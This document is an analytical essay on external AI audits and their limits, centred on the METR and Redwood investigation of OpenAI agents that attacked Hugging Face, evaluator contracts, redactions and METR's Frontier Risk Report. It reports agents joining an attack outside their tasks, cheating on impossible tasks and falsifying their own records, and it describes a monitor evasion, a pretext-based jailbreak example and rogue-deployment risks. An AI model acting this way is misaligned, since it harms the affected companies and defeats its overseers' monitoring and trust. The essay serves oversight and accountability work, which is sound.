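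They also counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three co-authors worked at METR and others at Apollo Research and Transluce, so several had a professional interest in audits becoming more common. The table's lists of what each level can detect are mostly predictions, because no one had achieved a level above AAL-1 when they wrote it.

Higher levels also increase access, scope and duration together. An AAL-1 audit examines one system over a few weeks, while an AAL-3 audit examines the whole company over years. The scheme has no obvious place for an audit that has full access but asks one narrow question. An agreement that promises "an AAL-2 audit" should therefore still specify the claims, systems and dates.

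### The expectations gap

Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors agree to do less than that. The gap has persisted even though the United States tightened its rules with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed.

This problem is worse in AI evaluation, because few people know what an ordinary AI audit involves. An AAL-1 auditor may catch honest errors but will probably miss deliberate deception by the company, and some other industries would not call this an audit. Barnes was trying to close a gap of this kind when she wrote in 2024 that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude.

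Readers can misunderstand any part of the scope. They may take "no evidence of dangerous abilities" to cover every model the company has, or assume that a finding from March still applies in October. Publishing the scope next to the finding would help those who read both. A developer benefits when readers think the audit covered more than it did, so it has little reason of its own to correct them.

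### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good case to study because its terms are public. OpenAI announced on 29 July 2026 that METR and Redwood Research would publish the terms and scope of their work along with their findings. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which appeared on 26 August, they did so in detail. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

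- which models took part in the attack, and whether OpenAI was using them internally or only testing them
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how this changed during the incident
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions
- whether separate copies of the models worked together
- whether the hacking test they were taking, ExploitGym, contributed to their behaviour

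OpenAI asked for the last question. The others closely resemble questions that METR had recently published as a guide to such investigations. But the agreement left out three topics from the guide: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had led to this behaviour. The parties also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

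OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. It told METR that it chose 26 June as the start because a model gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later, so in practice they studied one week.

The episode lasted more than two months. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents returned to OpenAI's networks, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said this later breach probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was putting things right.

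Shlegeris was speaking to the New York Times, which reported, in an article reprinted by The Indian Express, that OpenAI had "dictated the terms". That is fair for the dates but too strong for the questions, since METR had thought of most of them first. Still, the omissions left OpenAI's own conduct largely unexamined.

Some events fell within the audit's dates but outside its questions. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert about activity in its research environment on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. Judging whether that decision was reasonable at the time would have meant examining safeguards and incident response, which METR had agreed not to do. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the alert, but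 the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened.

As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free model usage, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators could read the agents' records only in OpenAI's offices, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, although METR had said investigators should be able to. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

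### From two days to six

The investigators planned to work for two days, starting on the evening of 29 July. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had used. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

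OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators did not know how much the search had missed. On 3 August they proposed a broader collection, but offered to go ahead without it if their report could state the limits clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because, it said, assembling the data would take substantially longer.

During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gap by taking a random sample of messages from the board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts the investigators could find. This sample was tiny, but OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

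OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had touched the main message board, much as the investigators had suggested. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

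The late transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They also discovered that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent. If the work had ended after two days as planned, they would have had to wait or publish with less than a third of the evidence.

Each extra visit required a renegotiation, and nothing in the published terms suggests that METR could have insisted on either one. OpenAI extended the work when the investigators showed the company what they were missing, but a less willing developer could have ended it on 31 July.

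### What the investigators could conclude

By the end, METR had found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and about 700 of them joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. METR estimated that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

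These figures make the analysis look more certain than it is. The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but said they might have missed it. They did find that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious.

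The investigation could not establish whether the incident was a one-off, what in the models' training had caused it, or whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent another. OpenAI's 37-page report and the external investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was out of scope. OpenAI told readers that METR and Redwood had conducted "an independent investigation of model alignment issues involved in this incident", which is accurate but does not indicate that they studied only a single week.

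OpenAI believes it was unusually open. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had invited the researchers in, had supported the publication of their report and would use what it learned to improve its support for future investigations. METR largely agreed. It praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR also admitted to worrying that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said this worry had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The same worry may have influenced its praise for OpenAI.

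Anthropic agreed to a wider inquiry a few weeks later, after its own models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported that METR would have eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend. METR could also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Anthropic had already reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported three incidents, then found a fourth after discovering that it had overlooked a set of sessions.

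## Publication rights, confidentiality and redaction

An evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement before it sees anything confidential, and the terms of that agreement determine what it may later tell the public. Even an evaluator with excellent access and a broad audit scope can be left without permission to publish any of its findings.

Developers seldom disclose these terms, but on 19 November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. The company calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual agreements may differ.

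### The clauses OpenAI published

The contract calls the evaluator the "Supplier" and treats three things as OpenAI's confidential information:

- anything about OpenAI's business, technology or research that the evaluator receives or comes across during the work
- the "Supplier Work Product", which the excerpts do not define but which presumably includes the evaluator's own results, notes and reports
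- the terms of the agreement itself

Companies commonly require contractors to keep the information they receive confidential, but making the evaluator's own results confidential goes further. Under such terms, a house inspector could not tell a buyer about damp, because his notes would count as the owner's confidential information. The terms themselves are also confidential, so an evaluator may not be free to explain why its report is so short.

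The contract has the usual exceptions to confidentiality for information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly got from someone else. The evaluator may use everything else only to do its work for OpenAI.

Under a separate publication clause, the evaluator keeps the right to use its work product for research, teaching and academic papers, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which suggests that OpenAI owns the results under some agreements. The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand. The evaluator must also submit the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

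The approval requirement applies even to a paper that contains no secrets. The excerpt doesn't state the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse or a deadline for its answer. In the body of the post, OpenAI describes a milder practice of reviewing publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. It adds that it never makes payment depend on the results. In a dispute, however, an evaluator would have to rely on the wording of its contract.

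The strictest terms cover unreleased models. Their outputs are confidential, as is anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the general public does not have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so this reason for confidentiality can end when the model is released. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", and evaluators often test an early snapshot that may never be released, even while OpenAI sells a later version under the same name. The research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack would also have stayed confidential, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

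The last excerpt is more generous because it ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Many details of how a developer trains its models would qualify, so the two-year limit may never apply to the information that best explains a model's behaviour.

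This excerpt also lets a researcher include results from the publicly available version of a model in a non-commercial paper. However, it refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" where the other excerpts refer to a "Supplier", so it may come from a different kind of agreement. In that case, an evaluator that signed the "Supplier" terms might have no two-year limit.

### A flaw in an unreleased model

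Suppose on 3 March an evaluator is testing a snapshot of a model that OpenAI plans to release in April. The model normally refuses to help with sabotage, but the evaluator finds that it will explain how to disable a hospital's backup generators if the user says the request is part of a fire drill.

The evaluator can tell OpenAI about the flaw the same day, since finding such flaws is its job. Within its own organisation, it may share the finding only with the project team. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar rules: only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see an unreleased model's outputs, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda".

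The evaluator needs OpenAI's written permission to tell anyone else, including hospitals, government bodies such as CAISI, and other developers, whose models may have the same flaw. The excerpt with the two-year limit allows disclosures that a law or a court requires, but this exception doesn't cover a voluntary warning. An unpublished clause in the contract might permit such a warning, or a law might protect the person who gives it.

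The version OpenAI releases determines what the evaluator may say in April. If OpenAI releases the exact snapshot the evaluator tested, the model is no longer confidential. The evaluator would still need approval to publish its results under the "Supplier" terms, but under the "Researcher" terms it could include results from the public version in a non-commercial paper without asking.

If OpenAI fixes the flaw before release, it releases a different version, and the findings about the snapshot stay confidential, so customers never learn that the flaw existed. This matters mainly if the fix is incomplete and the model still gives the same instructions to someone who mentions a gas leak drill. The evaluator could check this with an ordinary customer account. But the evaluator may use confidential information only in its work for OpenAI, and OpenAI could argue that it knew where to look only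 because of the earlier test. Someone who discovers the same trick independently has signed no such agreement and can publish it immediately.

OpenAI might also refuse permission to publish. The evaluator may then be unable to report the refusal, because it is arguably information about OpenAI that the evaluator obtained during the work. If the contract has the two-year limit, the evaluator may be able to speak eventually, but OpenAI will probably have replaced the model by then. It is also unclear when the two years begin, because they run from the disclosure of the information, and the evaluator found this flaw itself.

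### From veto to notice

A contract can give a developer several kinds of power over publication. A veto lets the developer stop the whole report for any reason. A right to approve the report for accuracy lets it delay publication until the evaluator corrects errors, but not object to the conclusion itself. A right of redaction lets it remove confidential passages, but it must allow the rest to be published. It matters a great deal whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. If the developer has only a right to notice, it can see a draft and comment, but the evaluator decides what to publish.

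| Developer's right | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Veto | OpenAI's published clauses, as worded; Anthropic's terms for SecureBio |
| Approval for accuracy and confidentiality | OpenAI's own account of how it applies those clauses |
| Redaction that the evaluator may not disclose | METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring system, summer 2026 |
| Redaction that the evaluator may disclose | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*; METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report; Anthropic's October agreement with METR; OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo |
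| Notice only | None of the above |

A developer's right to approve a report for accuracy can work much like a veto if the developer also decides what is accurate. The developer and the evaluator are most likely to disagree about the facts when a finding is unfavourable, and the developer often holds the records that would settle the disagreement.

The test of OpenAI's monitoring system shows how little an evaluator may be able to publish. CNA reported in October 2026 that OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

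Undisclosed redaction can mislead readers more than a veto on publication does. A veto leaves them with no report, so they know they have no findings to rely on. If a developer removes three paragraphs and the evaluator cannot disclose the removal, readers may take what is left for the whole report.

For the *Frontier Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. METR could also tell readers where a company had withheld something important.

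The Hugging Face report opened with a similar statement, in which METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. Such a statement covers only redactions. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, Reuters reported, and readers cannot tell how much milder this made it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter cited OpenAI's ability to redact content it didn't like, among other means of control, and added that the company could end the arrangement or limit future access if it disliked what the investigators wrote. OpenAI did have that leverage, but a right to redact is narrower than a right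 to edit, and many of the published findings were embarrassing to the company.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes closer than most to limiting the grounds for redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Each will list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

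### The developers' case for secrecy

Some information is dangerous to publish. If the evaluator in the example above had published the fire drill trick on 4 March, anyone with access to a similar model could have tried it before OpenAI had a fix. Security researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and a developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to do the same. This reason for delaying publication weakens once the flaw is fixed.

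Developers also spend large sums working out how to train their models, and a rival could get the details for free if a safety report included them. Companies outside AI generally forbid contractors to share such information too, so a confidentiality clause is not by itself a sign that a developer has something to hide.

Evaluators can also lose information by accident. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. It believed they reached no sensitive information in either incident. METR takes more care than most people would expect of a small nonprofit. It even makes a secret copy of its evaluation code for each unreleased model, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. Still, each additional evaluator that receives a developer's confidential documents is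 another place from which they could leak.

Confidentiality can help an evaluation. A developer that trusts an evaluator to keep documents confidential can share frank internal criticism, which gives the evaluator better evidence than the public will see. If the evaluator could publish anything it read, the developer's lawyers would probably screen the documents first.

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, a reward that a developer uses in training may have made its model good at programming and also taught it to cheat. A rival would want to know about the reward, and so would anyone trying to judge whether the next model will cheat.

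The case for secrecy is much weaker for the existence of a redaction than for its contents. A statement such as "The developer removed two paragraphs about training data, and our main conclusion depends on them" helps readers judge how far to trust the report while revealing almost nothing to rivals. There is similarly little reason to keep most contract terms secret. OpenAI published its clauses on approval and confidentiality without any obvious harm to its business.

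### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". The evaluators sought similar conditions across the industry in a public letter that month, which called for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

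The letter also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would fail this condition because of its other business with Anthropic.

The contract talks went less smoothly than the public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the parties were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators as they worked, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position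 in talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

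Neither reply really contradicts the sources. Anthropic's denial does not rule out that the description fitted some of its discussions, and the company confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied only approving the full text, and a company can control much of a report without approving every word. OpenAI's "standard practice" was also either fairly new or had exceptions. The clauses it had published eleven months earlier required written approval before any publication, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions from their work that summer. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but did not say whose contract it was.

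On 14 October METR made its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters because a three-month review of a draft can have much of the effect of a veto. By the time the review ends, the developer may have released another model, making a report on the old one less useful.

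Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR said its report would openly describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

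These terms are much better for METR than those Reuters' sources described ten days earlier. They came after a month of public promises and an open letter, and in the same week Reuters published its story. It is unclear which of these mattered most, or whether Anthropic had always intended to offer METR such terms. Evaluators with less standing got weaker terms. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

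Even a good contract leaves the developer free to choose a different evaluator next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly told CNBC that an auditor may wonder whether it will stop getting business after an unfavourable report.

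### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. These reviews are the best public evidence of how confidentiality affects what an evaluator can tell its readers.

In October 2025, Anthropic gave METR its pilot report on sabotage risk, both before and after redaction. It asked METR to comment publicly on how much had been removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were valid, whether it had reasonably balanced them against the public interest, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. They concealed technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic said that it wanted to prevent misuse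 and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR accepted both reasons.

METR asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted subject, the differences in ability between successive Claude models. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to be very dangerous and that the same was true of Opus 4.1. METR wanted readers to have some idea of why it agreed. Anthropic added some details about how the two models differed. It also disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) had gone into Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed that METR had found the estimate persuasive but did not publish the figure.

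An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant objections to Anthropic's report and 17 minor ones. The final version contained three significant objections and nine minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier objections, and some of the final ones were new. The private exchange therefore improved Anthropic's report but left readers with an incomplete picture of what had been wrong with its first draft.

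In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It recommended the review of the February version, which covered the report as METR had first received it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it thought that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis, and that Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model knew it was being evaluated. METR's confidence also depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator under tight editorial control would have had trouble publishing this, because it means that Anthropic's report was not enough by itself.

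In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report about the risks of AI that automates AI research. This time Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on particular redactions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explained that the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarised the results and left out the rest. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

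A right to disclose redactions would not have helped here, because it covers only passages that a developer writes and then removes. A developer can avoid redacting anything by leaving the evidence out of the report from the start. An agreement that aims for openness must therefore also let the evaluator list the important evidence that the public cannot see. METR did some of this voluntarily by trying to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

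The largest gap between what METR knew and what it could show came in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic finding out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate on well-specified tests, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow progress.

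That analysis matters a great deal for predicting future progress. People who agree that progress has doubled can still disagree about whether it will double again, depending on whether they expect research to run short of computing power or good ideas. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the redacted evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This is a commercial reason for the redaction, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who fears that AI research is moving too fast, because a full account of what made Anthropic faster might have sped up other developers too.

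Anthropic does not appear to have softened METR's alarming conclusions, although METR could not publish the best evidence for them. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote publicly that, on her reading of the report, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

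Readers had to decide how far to trust METR. A sceptic of rapid acceleration complained that the report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needed much more and better concrete evidence. The redactions also frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR could not show them its evidence without Anthropic's permission, so neither side could settle the argument.

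### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from developers' employees, who are bound by separate confidentiality rules. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak described himself as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement of 9 October, which described a thorough internal investigation and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had acknowledged. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said that it never dismisses anyone for that. It also said that many of its researchers already worked productively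 with outside safety organisations.

The researchers called this a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said someone at OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

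Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three researchers allegedly mishandled. They say it has not told them either. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that most outside commentators believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes with staff. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened in this case. An employer may also have legal reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private.

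People familiar with the matter had told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI parted ways with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, which implies that contact with an evaluator was at least part of its complaint.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals could make other employees wary of talking to outsiders. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If so, the evaluators had lost some of their access without any change to a contract.

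In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also urged it to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. thezvi pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that clear rules would be an early test of whether it did.

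Under the agreement OpenAI announced in November, Apollo may not publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and honest misunderstanding, but if only one employee witnessed something, Apollo cannot publish that account without OpenAI's confirmation.

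## How access and commitments are changed or withdrawn

Apollo and METR can rely on their terms only while their agreements last, and a developer can rewrite a public promise at any time. Suppose a developer signs a one-year agreement that gives an evaluator three weeks with every new model, and promises on its website that outsiders will test every model before release. Either promise can be changed or withdrawn before the year ends, and the people relying on it may not notice.

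### Five ways a promise gives way

| | Example | Who must consent | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | In June the two sides agree on two weeks per model, and the evaluator gets raw reasoning traces in return | Developer and evaluator | Those two; the public only if one of them may speak and does |
| Unilateral revision | The developer changes "every model" on its website to "every major model" | The developer alone | Anyone who compares the old text with the new |
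| Waiver | The evaluator accepts 12 days with one model, although it has a right to three weeks | The party that gives up its right | Usually only the two parties |
| Non-renewal | The agreement runs out in December and the developer does not sign another | Either party can decide this alone | The evaluator at once; the public perhaps when the next system card omits the evaluator |
| Breach | The developer cuts off access after one week and ignores the evaluator's protests | Nobody | The evaluator, if it can see what is missing; a court, if someone sues |

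None of these changes or withdrawals requires the public's consent, although the tests exist largely to protect the public. Only renegotiation, the case that the formal theory covers, requires the consent of both sides. An agreement can also give one party the right to leave early. A developer that uses this right breaks no promise, and the effect is much like non-renewal on a date it chooses.

The US government's testing agreements are a weak example of renegotiation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed them in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as memorandums of understanding, which gave the institute access to models before and after release but did not legally bind anyone. In May 2026 officials said that the government had renegotiated its Biden-era agreements under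 President Trump, according to CGTN (2026). A party to a non-binding memorandum can refuse new terms, but it cannot hold the other side to the old ones, as a party to a binding contract normally can.

Removing a developer's right of approval from a contract protects an evaluator for longer than a waiver covering one report. CNA reported that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR publish its assessments without prior approval. Because the new agreement leaves out the right of approval, METR can publish without asking until the agreement changes or ends. If Anthropic had kept the right and waived it for one report, METR would have had to ask again for the next.

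### The Frontier Risk Report and its silent exit

METR wrote a right to leave into the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*. The process, as METR describes it, had four steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.
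2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public information about itself METR could publish, and could redact or anonymise the rest.
4. METR wrote the public report, which came out in May 2026 and ran to over 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned date. They could comment on it, and METR made minor edits, but they had no right to approve it.

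A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information in step 3, and METR would not announce that it had left. METR called this a "silent exit". A company could therefore read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay.

A statement at the top of the public report says that the companies withheld nothing important except where noted. The statement covers only the "participating companies". If a company had left, its entire private report would have been excluded, and the statement would still have been true. METR also decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and it has said that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without any note to readers.

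### What a reader can infer

Suppose ten developers join an assessment like METR's, and four of them have a serious flaw in how they monitor their AI agents. The evaluator finds all four flaws and describes them in its private reports. Three of the four developers then leave silently. The public report covers the remaining seven developers and finds the flaw at one of them, or 14%, compared with 40% of the ten that started.

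Every sentence in that report could be accurate, and it still serves a reader who wants to know about one of the seven remaining developers, because the evaluator examined each of them properly. Readers go wrong if they treat the seven as typical of the industry. If the evaluator had announced that three developers had left, readers could at least have worked out that between one and four of the ten had the flaw, even without knowing why the three left.

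Keeping departures secret also changes what readers should think about developers the report doesn't mention. Suppose ten other developers never joined, and four of them have the flaw. Adding the three that left, all of which have it, 13 developers are missing from the report and seven of them (54%) have the flaw. Readers can't tell which three left, so the six sound developers that never joined look somewhat worse than they should. If the departures had been public, readers would have suspected the three that left, and in this example they would have been right.

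The numbers depend on why developers leave. If three of the ten had dropped out for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's findings, such as their lawyers running out of time, the rate among the remaining seven would on average still be 40%. A reader of the published report cannot tell why developers left, or whether any did. A list of four participants would look the same whether four companies had started or five.

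A company's ability to leave silently affects claims about the industry more than the report's findings about the four named companies. The report's main finding was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. If companies with worse results had left, the report would make the industry look safer than it was, so that possibility is not a good reason to dismiss the warning.

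### METR's reasons for offering it

METR said its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit. The same concern made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". One reader commented on METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

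A better argument for the silent exit than keeping the companies friendly is that it may persuade more of them to join. In the example above, the developers that suspected a flaw might have refused to take part if leaving meant public embarrassment. The evaluator would then never have examined them, and the three that left would not have received a private report on what was wrong. The public loses very little from the silent exit if those developers would otherwise have stayed away, but it misses three bad results if they would have joined anyway. METR had reason to worry that companies would stay away, because it was asking four rivals to try something with no established template. That worry becomes less convincing once a company has been through the process and knows what to expect.

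The companies did allow some embarrassing material to appear. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might cover a model's reasoning.

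METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The first report named the companies that took part, so it would be easier to notice if one dropped out of the second round. But good terms in one agreement do not carry over to the next. The redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic did matter to its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

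### Britain loses early access and regains it

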